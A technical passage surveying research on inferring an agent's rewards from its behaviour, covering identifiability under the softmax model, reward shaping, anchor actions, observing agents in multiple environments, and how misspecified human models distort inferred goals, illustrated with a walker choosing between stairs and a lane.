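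Another reply is that a very weak assumption may be enough, such as that people are at least somewhat rational. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assumed only that an agent learns from experience, so that its average loss per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then find the best action by guessing that it is whatever the agent did last. But the observer can't learn how much better that action is, because an agent that always takes the stairs satisfies the assumption whether the stairs are slightly better than the lane or far better. An observer who assumes that the agent is moving towards a softmax policy, and knows β, can estimate the value of every action from how often the agent takes it.

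The weaker assumption excludes only the anti-greedy pair among the degenerate pairs. It allows the others because an agent with zero rewards never loses anything, and neither does an agent rewarded only for doing what it does. The assumption can also be false. For example, a walker who wrongly believes the lane is flooded and never checks will keep losing time every morning.

Everitt and colleagues give another reason for caution about weak assumptions. In their setting, a machine can do very badly even if it knows that at most two states give false reward signals. With ten suspect states, its long-run reward per step can be 0.9 below the best achievable, on a scale where no state is worth more than 1.

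A third reply, to ask people what they want, faces the same problem, because the policy already includes everything a person would say and their statements are more behaviour to interpret. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) compares these statements to a dishonest politician's speech, which nobody should take literally. A machine could learn a great deal from books and psychology papers if it already had a concept of preference, but otherwise it would learn only that people write such things.

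Sammy Martin, commenting on the post, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people are often more impatient in their actions than in their stated preferences. If the underlying preference is the same in both cases, the difference must come from bias. This comparison could reduce the assumptions needed, but Martin accepts that the observer would still need to know something about what counts as a bias.

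All these replies accept the conclusion and propose ways to work within it. Armstrong says that people who tell him the missing assumption is obviously true no longer really disagree with him. The practical question is how many assumptions a machine would need. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences would be enough for a machine to interpret everything else people have written about the subject. In his pessimistic scenario, the brain uses the same machinery for biases and preferences, and the machine makes mistakes on cases the labels don't cover. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes his own research agenda, in which the machine does most of the inference but people build in the assumptions and definitions.

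### Replies that reject a premise

Some critics argue that an observer could also look inside the agent, rather than rely on behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which this seems to help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob is betting confidently. Alice decides to call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands. She may want to win money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think from his manner that he has the winning cards. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

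If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But this works only if the observer knows what each part of the program represents. In a second post called *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about an agent:

- Black-box knowledge covers what the agent does in every situation.
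- White-box knowledge also covers the algorithm inside, but without labels on its parts.
- Structured white-box knowledge includes the labels, such as "beliefs" and "preferences".

Armstrong thinks simplicity is very effective for getting from the first kind to the second, but not from the second to the third. If two parts are connected in the same way, one could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" between them. One could also give these labels to two tiny channels that pass information along, and count nearly all of the agent as the part that selects actions. That labelling is simpler than a sensible one because it needs fewer boundaries, and it closely resembles the indifferent planner.

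*Humans have no values* describes an agent whose goals remain uncertain even though its algorithm is fully known. The agent presses one button until someone outside presses a switch, then presses a second button instead. The switch might be brain surgery that makes the agent act against its wishes, a release from obligations that had always kept it from pressing the second button, or a change in which button it enjoys pressing, and the algorithm fits all three descriptions.

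Physical signs have the same limitation. A red face and shouting are good evidence of anger, but only to an observer who already knows that they go with anger. Armstrong would explicitly give the machine this assumption and others, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. So he accepts that internal evidence is useful, but thinks normative assumptions are still necessary.

A deeper objection is that the theorem treats preferences too loosely. At Armstrong's July 2020 talk on the result, Daniel Filan pointed out that not everything in the head that affects decisions is a preference. Preferring something, for instance, makes you more inclined to choose it. Armstrong agreed that a richer definition was needed, and said that each addition to it would rule out more of the wrong answers. He said the loose assumptions in his own example were not nearly enough, but he hoped that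 a machine would not need too many handcrafted ones.

A reader of *Is my result wrong* compares values to the files on a computer. Nobody would find a file by examining every transistor, but files are still a useful way to describe what the machine does. The reader thinks the argument that people have no definite values would also show that computers have no files. The reader proposes to define values by assuming, roughly, that what people do serves their values better than most other things they could have done. This rejects the premise that any function could be someone's reward function. But the definition plays the same role as a normative assumption, and it would misidentify the values of someone who usually chooses badly.

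Another reader, commenting on Armstrong's post about black boxes, challenges the claim about simplicity with the example of a hockey match in which the teams change ends after the first period. A description that separates what each team wants from how it plays needs only one change when they switch, so a machine looking for short descriptions might discover preferences without help. Armstrong replies that this may be right, but that a division that seems simple to people may not be simple to a machine without human ideas about minds, and that researchers should test it. The test would not rule out the reversed pair, because a description of a team that wants to lose and always chooses badly would also need only one change.

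## Whether more varied observations can separate goals, costs and rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knew nothing about the agent's planner. Suppose another observer knows that the agent follows the softmax rule, knows what every action does, and has watched long enough to measure how often the agent takes each action in each state. This observer still can't work out the reward function, but the softmax rule lets us identify exactly what information is missing, and often which further observation would supply it.

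### What action frequencies reveal

Under the softmax rule, the probability of an action is exp(β × (Q(s, a) − V(s))). Taking logarithms for two actions in the same state and subtracting one from the other removes V(s):

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = β × (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))

The observer can measure the left-hand side. If a walker going to A takes the stairs on 119 of 1,000 mornings and the lane on the rest, the left-hand side is log(0.119 / 0.881) ≈ −2, so β times the difference in value between the stairs and the lane is about −2.

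His mistakes show how much he prefers the lane. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an observer can infer very little about the rewards of an agent that always chooses the best action.

However, the frequencies determine only the product of β and the difference in value. If every cost doubles and β halves, every Q and V doubles and the policy stays the same. This holds in every environment and for any planning horizon, so watching the walker in more places cannot separate the size of his costs from his rationality. Multiplying the costs and β by −1 also leaves the policy unchanged, which is why the sensible walker and his contrary double from earlier sections behave identically.

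Suppose the council charges £1 to use the stairs, and the left-hand side falls from −2 to −2.5. The pound matters a quarter as much to the walker as the difference between the routes, so the observer can infer that the walker would pay £4 to avoid the longer route. But if another walker hardly responds to the charge, the observer can't tell whether she is careless or doesn't mind losing a pound. Comparing the same person on calm and hurried mornings would help only if the observer assumed that hurrying changes β but not the costs.

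Most of the results below therefore treat β as known. The walker's β is 1 from here on.

### Different rewards, same policy

A task with n states and k actions in each has n × k rewards. The action frequencies in each state add up to 1, so the observer measures only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves one unknown for each state. Economists have known about this shortfall since Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

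The softmax rule and the soft Bellman equation show what the missing numbers are. Together they give

r(s, a) = (1/β) × log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except V, the value of each state. Cao and colleagues prove that if γ is below 1 and the agent has some chance of taking each action, V could be any function of the state, and each choice of V gives exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy.

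The simplest choice is V = 0 everywhere. The reward for each action is then (1/β) × log π(a | s), so the agent gets more reward for the actions it takes more often and gains nothing by planning ahead. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses this reward function as a starting point for finding the others. It closely resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair, although the planner here is more plausible.

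Any two reward functions that fit the policy differ by what Ng, Harada and Russell called potential-based shaping in 1999:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Φ(s′)

where Φ, the potential, is any function of the state. The additions cancel along the way. On a path through states s₀, s₁ and s₂, the agent gains Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁) on the first step and γΦ(s₁) − γ²Φ(s₂) on the second, and so on. The total is Φ(s₀) whichever route it takes, so the agent has no reason to change its route.

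For example, the walker's route to A by the stairs is the stairs followed by a terrace of 5 steps. If the observer knows that the lane costs 4, he can infer from how often the walker takes each route that the stairs and terrace together cost 6, but not how the 6 divides between them. The stairs could cost 1 and the terrace 5, or the stairs 4 and the terrace 2, perhaps because the terrace is pleasant to walk along. Setting Φ to 3 on the terrace and 0 elsewhere turns the first pair of costs into the second.

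Both pairs predict his present behaviour perfectly. The table shows how often he would take the stairs after various changes that he knows about.

| Change | If the stairs cost 1 and the terrace 5 | If the stairs cost 4 and the terrace 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 12% |
| A charge adds 1 to the cost of the stairs | 5% | 5% |
| An escalator halves the cost of the stairs | 18% | 50% |
| A new entrance to A opens at the top of the stairs | 95% | 50% |

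Shaping moved 3 units of cost from the terrace to the stairs, which made no difference as long as he always used the two together. With the new entrance, he no longer has to walk along the terrace, so the predictions now differ.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that if rewards may also depend on the next state, softmax behaviour does not determine the potential, how an action's reward is divided among its possible results, or the rewards for transitions the agent can never make.

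### Knowing the reward for one action

One way to find the missing values is to know the reward for one action in every state, which researchers call an anchor action. If J is that action, the formula for the reward becomes an equation for V:

V(s) = r(s, J) − (1/β) × log π(J | s) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, J) × V(s′)

Each state gives one such linear equation, and when γ is below 1 the equations have exactly one solution. The observer can then calculate every other reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that knowing a weighted average of the rewards in each state is also enough. In medicine, for example, this average could come from records of how patients fared under usual care.

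Researchers often assume the anchor instead of measuring it. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) gives the example of a firm that pays to enter a market, pays fixed costs while it is there and recovers some scrap value when it leaves. Data on these amounts are rare, so researchers usually set one of them to zero. If they wrongly set the scrap value to zero, the model undervalues entry, and the estimated entry cost has to be too low, or even negative, to explain why firms enter. The model still fits the firms' past choices, but it can mispredict the effect of subsidising a percentage of entry costs, and even get the direction of the change wrong.

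*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) argues that a prediction isn't really identified if it depends on an arbitrary choice of this kind. That seems right, and an easy check is to change the assumed anchor and see whether the prediction changes.

Sometimes the observer can measure V instead. Kalouptsidi and colleagues did this for American farmland, where owners decide whether to plant crops and face costs when they change the use of a field. An earlier study by Scott had assumed that some of these switching costs were zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues rejected that assumption after adding data on resale prices, which should reflect what owners expect to get from their fields. The model predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns with or without the assumption, but it predicted opposite responses to a rise in the cost of replanting,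 similar to a fertiliser tax.

Land resale prices supplied the missing information about the value of each state, but only under further assumptions about how land markets work. For most agents, the states have no resale price, so this source of information isn't available.

### Watching in a second environment

Another way to find the missing values is to observe the agent in a second environment. In each environment, the reward functions that fit the agent's policy differ by shaping for that environment. A wrong reward function fits both policies only if its difference from the true one counts as shaping in both environments.

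Cao and colleagues state the condition exactly. Let the two environments have transition probabilities P and P̃ and discount factors γ and γ̃. They are value-distinguishing if the equation

w(s) − γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ × Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) × w̃(s′)

can hold for every state and action only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. If the agent has the same rewards in both environments and follows the softmax rule with a known β, its two policies then determine the reward function up to an added constant. The constant doesn't affect behaviour. There are n × k equations and only 2n unknowns, so with three or more actions the condition usually holds if the actions have sufficiently varied effects.

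The new entrance would be enough to distinguish the two pairs of costs for the walker. If he takes the stairs 95% of the time after it opens, they cost 1, and if he takes them half the time, they cost 4. The charge would not help, since his predicted response to it is the same under both pairs. An observer choosing between two explanations should therefore look for a change for which they predict different responses.

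The condition guarantees an answer only with unlimited data. Suppose a gate at the top of the stairs gives direct access to A on 1% of mornings, chosen at random, and the walker can't tell in advance which. He would take the stairs 12.5% of the time if they cost 1 and 12.1% if they cost 4. Telling these cases apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly 40,000 trips. Cao and colleagues warn that when two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the measured frequencies can become large errors in the inferred rewards. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example that meets the formal condition for identification. In that example, a reward function that makes both observed agents nearly optimal still performs very badly in a new environment.

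### Watching agents with different horizons

The two environments may also differ only in the discount factor, which in practice means watching two agents who want the same things but care differently about the future. Suppose a second walker has the same costs but a γ of 0.5, and that each stretch of the route counts as one step, so the terrace comes one step after the stairs. For her, the stairs route costs 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 if the stairs cost 1, and 4 + 1 = 5 if they cost 4. With the lane at 4, she takes the stairs 62% of the time if they cost 1 and 27% if they cost 4. The observer has to know both discount factors and assume that the two walkers mind stairs equally, which I doubt is true of most pairs of people who differ in patience.

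A deadline can have the same effect with a single agent. Just before the deadline, the agent's choice depends only on the immediate reward and the final outcome, while earlier choices also depend on later rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that the way a policy changes as the deadline approaches can identify the rewards up to a constant, if the rewards don't change over time and the observer knows the value of each final outcome. There must also be a time at which the agent could be in any of the states, and its possible sequences of actions must divide its time among the states in enough different ways. When the result of every action is certain, it is enough that the agent can stay in its starting state, can reach every other state within d steps and has at least d + 1 steps in all.

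### Predictions that survive without a unique reward

An observer may be able to predict how agents would respond to a change without knowing their exact reward function. In their 2021 paper, Kalouptsidi and colleagues work out which predictions are the same for every reward function that fits the data. The predictions are the same if the change adds a known amount to a reward, such as a charge for using the stairs, or removes an action, for example by closing one of several routes. They usually differ if the change alters rewards by a percentage, changes where actions lead, or gives one group the rewards of another. Reward functions that predict the same behaviour may still imply different effects on the agents' welfare.

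Comparisons between policies also remain valid if the environment stays the same. Shaping adds Φ(s) to the value of every policy that starts in s, so the difference between two policies doesn't change. A navigation app could therefore use any reward function that fits to rank routes correctly on today's streets, but the ranking might be wrong for a traveller with a different discount factor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that no model of behaviour that allows for potential-based shaping can guarantee the right optimal policies for a new discount factor, except in trivial environments.

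Fewer predictions are safe when agents respond to one another. If the walker avoids crowds, a charge for the stairs changes both their cost and how crowded they are. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that predictions about added amounts, such as this charge, are safe for a single agent but can fail here, because other agents' choices affect an agent much as a change in the environment would.

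When a prediction isn't unique, the observer can still give a range. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) calculates the highest and lowest values of a prediction under mild assumptions, such as positive costs. It applies this method to Das, Roberts and Tybout's earlier study of export subsidies, which found that subsidising export revenue gave the best return and subsidising the cost of starting to export gave the worst. This ranking holds under weaker assumptions than the original study made, but not if the amount firms recover when they stop exporting can vary with circumstances. In that case, subsidising the cost of starting could be best.

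Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much this uncertainty matters for a particular use:

uninformativeness = smallest value, over all choices x, of (largest loss from x under any reward function that fits)

Suppose the observer must predict how often the walker will use the stairs after the new entrance opens, and knows only that the stairs cost between 1 and 4. The walker will then use them between 50% and 95% of the time. The safest guess is about 73%, which could be wrong by 23 percentage points. For the charge, the uninformativeness is 0. The same record can therefore provide all the information needed for one prediction and very little for another. However, the measure reflects only the worst case, as does Armstrong and Mindermann's regret bound.

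### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

So far, the walker has known what his actions do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an observer can predict an AI agent in new conditions when its beliefs about the world are unknown. They assume that the agent chooses whatever it expects to work best and correctly predicts the results of its decisions in the original environment. The observer sees those decisions and their results, including how well each decision served the agent's goal.

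In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The results also depend on blood pressure, and the AI will now treat patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. In the original data, 40% of patients were at that level. Among them, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. It seems obvious that the AI will choose treatment 1.

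But the data don't show what would happen to the other 60% if a drug moved them to that level, and the AI could believe anything about them. It could expect treatment 1 to work for 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 for 20% to 80%. The advantage it sees in treatment 1 therefore lies between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

Bellot and colleagues prove that this comparison is exact. When an intervention fixes a variable at z and the AI has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out a decision d* if and only if, for some other decision d,

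P(z and success | d) > P(z and success | d*) + 1 − P(z | d*)

The worst the AI could expect from d must be better than the best it could expect from d*. If the fixed level was already common in the original data, the observer can rule out more decisions. Watching the agent in several environments also narrows the range. But if the AI knows only that something has changed, not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

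The range widens if the assumptions are only roughly true. If the AI's beliefs may differ from the data by up to 0.1 (in total variation distance), the lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. If the AI pursues a substitute goal that it achieves in at least 90% of the cases where the treatment works, the lowest possible advantage is −0.64. Behaviour also can't show whether an AI believes that it treats people fairly, meaning that someone would have done equally well had they belonged to another group. Any behaviour is compatible with this belief and with beliefs far from it.

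These limits are worst cases over all possible beliefs, many of them strange. An observer who knows something about how the AI learned, or about what causes what, can narrow them. The result still adds something important to the earlier ones, because in the main example the observer already knows the goal and is uncertain only about the beliefs.

### Choosing what to watch

Some environments reveal more about an agent's goals than others, so the observer should choose the more informative ones. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for softmax agents with a known β, whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each environment, the method calculates how strongly the agent's policy would respond to a small change in each combination of weights. If the policy wouldn't respond, the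 environment can't reveal that combination. The observer first watches the agent in every available environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one expected to add most to what the observer already knows.

Villin and colleagues prove that the loss from planning with the inferred rewards then shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, and that after the first phase the rate of this decrease doesn't depend on how many environments are available. In a new environment, features that none of the available environments could reveal may cause an additional loss, which more demonstrations can't remove.

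The method was tested on simulated agents. The table shows the largest loss of reward (multiplied by 100) in 1,000 new environments, after 100 demonstrations in a set of ten environments. In some sets, all the environments differed from one another to a similar degree, while other sets combined environments that were nearly alike with unusual ones.

| How the observer chose environments | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
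|---|---|---|
| Most informative from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Each in turn, then most informative | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each in turn throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| The same one every time | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Variety accounts for most of the gain in the first column, while careful choice matters more in the second. Skipping the first phase worked best, although the proof requires that phase. In a test with 100 mazes, choosing the most informative maze from the start needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as 100 taken from each maze in turn. The method often chose mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any goal. If an agent wanders at random in such a maze, it has no preference among the squares it can reach.

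*Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to limits on an agent's thinking. Its simulated agents choose a path through a branching tree. Each point in the tree has a reward of −4, −2, 2 or 4, which an agent can reveal before choosing by giving up 1 unit of reward. The observer knows the rewards and tries to infer how many steps ahead the agent plans (1, 2 or 3) and how many revealed rewards it can remember (2 or 5). Dubey and colleagues score each tree by its expected information gain, the average amount by which the agent's behaviour should reduce the observer's uncertainty.

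The observer's accuracy depended heavily on the depth of the tree. With two levels, every kind of agent behaved the same way, so the observer identified the right combination of planning and memory 17% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Accuracy rose to 65% with three levels, 80% with four and 88% with five. When only the planning horizon was unknown, accuracy rose from 33% with two levels to 72% with six.

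No tree was best for every purpose. Trees with five levels gave the most information about five of the six kinds of agent, but trees with three levels gave the most per click for four of them, which would matter in experiments where volunteers tire. Dubey and colleagues also trained a neural network to approximate the slow calculation, and its ranking of eight trees had a correlation of 0.905 with the exact ranking. But in the test with both limits unknown, picking the deepest tree worked equally well. The study involved no people and, like Jacob and colleagues' chess test, measured the limits of agents whose goals were already known.

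### If the softmax rule may be false

Records from several environments can show that the softmax rule is false, but a record from only one can't, because any policy that gives every action a positive probability fits some reward function. Suppose the £1 charge lowers the log odds of taking the stairs by 0.5 before the new entrance opens and by 2 afterwards. If β and the walker's dislike of losing a pound stay the same, the softmax rule implies the same fall both times. So either the rule is false or at least one of those two quantities changed.

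But passing such tests doesn't prove the rule, because the walker who enjoys costs and chooses badly passes all of them too. If the observer allows every possible planner, no amount of variety helps. The observer can treat the environment as part of the state, so the agent's behaviour in a thousand environments is one larger policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to it.

The negative results still hold when the planner is unknown, because allowing more planners can only add explanations. Predictions of what the agent will do in situations already observed also hold, since they depend only on the policy. Anchor actions, second environments and different horizons no longer identify the rewards, because the proofs that they do so all use the softmax formula to convert action frequencies into values.

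In a real case, the observer can make progress by listing the plausible explanations and finding changes for which they predict different responses. Suppose the walker is known to be going to A and usually takes the stairs. The table shows how the observer could separate four explanations, assuming the walker notices the paving unless he already believes the lane is under water.

| Why he takes the stairs | The council paves the muddy lane | Someone shows him that the lane isn't flooded | The council charges for the stairs |
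|---|---|---|---|
| He dislikes mud | Uses the stairs less | No change | Uses the stairs less |
| He likes the view | No change | No change | Uses the stairs less |
| He believes the lane is flooded | No change | Uses the stairs less | Little change |
| He prefers worse routes | Uses the stairs more | No change | Uses the stairs more |

Each explanation predicts a different row, so a few weeks of observation after each change could distinguish between them. The experimenter should make the changes separately and reserve one more, such as the new entrance, to test whether the best-fitting explanation also predicts something new. The change in the middle column is the most useful for separating goals from mistakes, because it alters what the walker believes but not the routes.

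The experiment can help the observer choose only among the explanations on the list. A walker who takes the stairs to avoid a neighbour on the lane would respond to all three changes just like one who enjoys the view. Watching the walker while the neighbour is on holiday would separate these two explanations, but only an observer who had thought of the neighbour would know to try it.

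## How far a wrong assumption moves the inferred goal

An observer who never considers the neighbour will have a wrong model of the walker. Nearly every model of a real person is wrong, and the practical question is how much harm the error does. The walker example has already illustrated three kinds of harm: the observer may rank the wrong destination first, be too sure of the right one, or infer costs that predict the walker perfectly but lead to bad plans once his surroundings change.

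Researchers have mostly measured one of these harms at a time, so some results that look contradictory are about different things.

### Wrong models that still find the right rewards

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when an observer can be wrong about how an agent chooses and still infer the right rewards. Let f be the observer's model of the agent's planner and g the real planner. If the agent's true reward function is R, the observer sees the policy g(R) and looks for a reward function R′ that produces the same policy under f, so that f(R′) = g(R). The model f is robust to g if every such R′ is equivalent to R.

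R′ and R can count as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. The stricter standard matters to a helper who can't offer the best option and has to choose among worse ones. Both standards concern the harm of optimising the wrong reward function. The framework assumes unlimited data, so neither standard measures the observer's confidence.

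The table shows what an observer who assumes the softmax rule can rely on. It applies to the version of that rule in which the agent expects its own later choices to be perfect, provided every action has a nonzero probability.

| How the agent really chooses | Right best policies? | Right order of all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax rule with a different positive β | Yes | Yes |
| Softmax rule with a positive β that varies between states | Yes | Not guaranteed |
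| Any other rule that makes the best action the most frequent | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| A rule that can make a worse action the most frequent | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Softmax rule with a different discount factor | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

An observer who assumes perfect choice has no such protection. Skalse and Abate prove that this model isn't robust to any error at all.

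A wrong β is harmless here if the observer leaves the scale of the rewards open, because doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward, which changes no ranking. If the observer fixes the scale, a wrong β can distort the inferred costs. Suppose a walker heading for A has a β of 1 and minds a muddy step 1.5 times as much as a dry one, so that the lane costs him 5 and the stairs 6. An observer who assumes a β of 0.5 and fixes the cost of every dry step and stair at 1 will conclude from how often he takes each route that mud costs no more than dry ground. In goal recognition, where the observer fixes all the costs, a wrong β instead makes the observer too confident or not confident enough about the goal.

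The two versions of the softmax rule aren't interchangeable either. For example, one street might lead to the goal at a cost of 4, while another leads to a square with three onward routes, each with a total cost of 4.5. With β = 1, an agent that follows the soft Bellman equation values the second street at −4.5 + log 3 = −3.40 and takes it 65% of the time. An observer who uses the ordinary Bellman equation will wrongly infer that the second street has the cheapest route.

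### Measuring the distance between reward functions

A reward function can fail these tests by a little or by a lot. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure how far apart two reward functions are. They remove the parts of each function, such as shaping, that can't affect how it ranks policies. They then scale what remains to the same size and take half the straight-line distance between the results. This distance, d, is 0 if the two functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs are largely unrelated, and their distance is about 0.5. If d is small, optimising one function instead of the other can lose only a small share of the available reward.

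The model f is ε-robust to g if it meets four conditions:

1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), d(R₁, R₂) is at most ε.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), d(R₁, R₂) is at most ε.
3. The model f can produce every policy that g can produce.
4. The models f and g are different.

The first condition limits the error in the inferred rewards. The second requires f to work when it is the right model, and the third ensures the observer never sees behaviour that f rules out.

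Suppose also that f gives two reward functions the same policy only when the distance between them is 0, which is true of the softmax rule. Then f is ε-robust to a different model g if and only if

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every R

where t is some rule that moves each reward function by a distance of at most ε.

To prove this, first assume that such a t exists and that f(R₁) = g(R₂). Then f(R₁) = f(t(R₂)), so the distance between R₁ and t(R₂) is 0. The distance between t(R₂) and R₂ is at most ε, so R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart. The second and third conditions follow directly from the assumptions. For the other direction, assume that f is ε-robust to g. For each R, the third condition provides a reward function t(R) that gives the policy g(R) under f. By the first condition, t(R) is at most ε from R.

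A wrong model causes only a small error in the inferred rewards exactly when the agent behaves as the model would predict for someone with slightly different rewards. For example, a walker with a mild habit of keeping left acts as if the left-hand side carried a small bonus, so an observer who doesn't know about the habit will be only slightly wrong. If the walker instead thinks the lane is flooded, they act as if the lane carried a large penalty, and an observer who doesn't know this will make an equally large error.

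### Small errors in the discount factor and the dynamics

By this measure, even a tiny error in the discount factor γ can be serious. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's γ differs from the agent's at all, no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed on the distance between the inferred and true goals. The result holds for perfect choice and both versions of the softmax rule, in any environment where the choice of action makes a difference.

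This happens because shaping depends on γ. Suppose an agent can go straight home or stop at a café on the way, and an observer assumes γ = 0.95. Adding 95 to the reward for entering the café and subtracting 100 from the reward for leaving it does not change the stop's value for this observer, because 95 − 0.95 × 100 = 0. With γ = 0.9, the same change makes the stop worth 95 − 90 = 5 more. Scaling up both changes would widen the gap without limit, even if the two discount factors were 0.95 and 0.9499.

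However, the theorem compares both reward functions under a single discount factor. If an observer infers a softmax agent's rewards with the wrong γ, then plans with the same wrong γ in the same environment, the two errors cancel. The observer will still choose the agent's most frequent actions, which for this agent are the best ones. Problems arise if someone later corrects the discount factor but keeps the inferred rewards, or if the agent's impatience was a mistake that a helper shouldn't copy.

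Wrong assumptions about the results of actions have a similar effect. Skalse and Abate describe an agent on a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward function might give 1 for each of these moves. Another might give −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one, which also averages 1. If both functions give the opposite rewards for moves to the left, the agent behaves identically under both. But without slipping, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left. An observer who doesn't know the grid is slippery will infer the same rewards in both cases, and the inferred rewards must be at least 0.5 away from one of the two true functions.

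In the worst case, small errors in the measured policy can also move the inferred goal a long way. A person who barely prefers the stairs and one who barely prefers the lane both take each route about half the time, so a tiny error in the frequencies can reverse the inferred preference. Still, a person who barely cares which route they take loses very little when the observer gets the preference backwards. The distance between reward functions doesn't reflect how small this loss is, because it scales every reward function to the same size.

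These are worst cases over all reward functions, including ones with huge rewards that nearly cancel. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling some of these out could restore the guarantees. In an example from their earlier paper, a wrong discount factor may do no harm if the agent gets a reward for only one transition, such as arriving at its destination. That is reassuring for goal recognition, but it holds only when actions have certain results. An impatient agent may risk a quick route that could fail when a patient agent would not.

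### The worst case and the usual case

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) compares the error in the inferred reward parameters, such as the value of a goal or the position of a target, with the KL divergence between the agent's policy and the assumed one. This divergence is the average of log(p/q) over the agent's actions, where p is the agent's probability of taking an action and q is the probability under the assumed policy.

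For their worst case, they take any set of demonstrations with continuous actions and construct an agent whose policy is arbitrarily close to the assumed policy in every state. Each demonstrated action is the agent's most likely one, yet the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible. In their example, the agent picks a number between 0 and 1. It prefers low numbers but greatly overvalues a tiny interval next to 1. An observer who sees it pick 1 infers that it prefers high numbers.

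Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, with good reason. The bias has to fall exactly on the actions the observer happens to see, and the agent would hardly ever choose a number in such a narrow interval.

Their positive result requires the policies to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. They then prove that

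average squared error in the parameters ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence

where the divergence is an average over the states that the agent visits, calculated with its true rewards.

With unlimited data, the inferred parameters fit the behaviour at least as well as the true ones, but no parameters can predict it better than the agent's own probabilities. Replacing the true parameters with the inferred ones therefore improves the average log probability by at most the KL divergence. If the two sets of parameters are a distance x apart, the curvature implies that this improvement is at least c × x² / 2, and rearranging gives the bound.

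The bound's usefulness depends on c. When an agent chooses between two routes, β = 1, and the unknown parameter is the difference in the routes' values, the curvature is p × (1 − p). Here p is the probability that the agent takes a given one of the routes. The curvature is 0.25 when the agent takes each route half the time and about 0.01 when it takes one route 99% of the time. The bound is about 25 times looser in the second case, because an agent that almost always makes the same choice reveals little about how strongly it prefers that route.

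The condition can also fail in an ordinary setting. On one small grid, going up is the best first move if the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. An observer who sees the agent go up has two separate ranges to choose from, and a small error in the model could make the wrong range fit better.

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in three grid mazes with lava, a nearby prize worth 1 and a more distant goal worth 3, whose value the observer had to infer. Some simulated agents underestimated the 30% chance of slipping, and others were short-sighted. The researchers also used the game Lunar Lander, where the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad. There, the agents misjudged the effect of their thrusters or had not finished learning to fly. In every case, the error in the inferred parameter grew at most in proportion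 to the divergence between the policies.

In a test with real behaviour, the researchers recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gave the observer a series of models that mixed this imitation with near-perfect play. The more a model resembled the imitation, the more accurately the observer located the pad. This is encouraging, but the more accurate models were partial copies of the players' own behaviour. An observer using a new theory of human error may not improve as smoothly. The test also did not measure how well a lander would fly using the inferred rewards.

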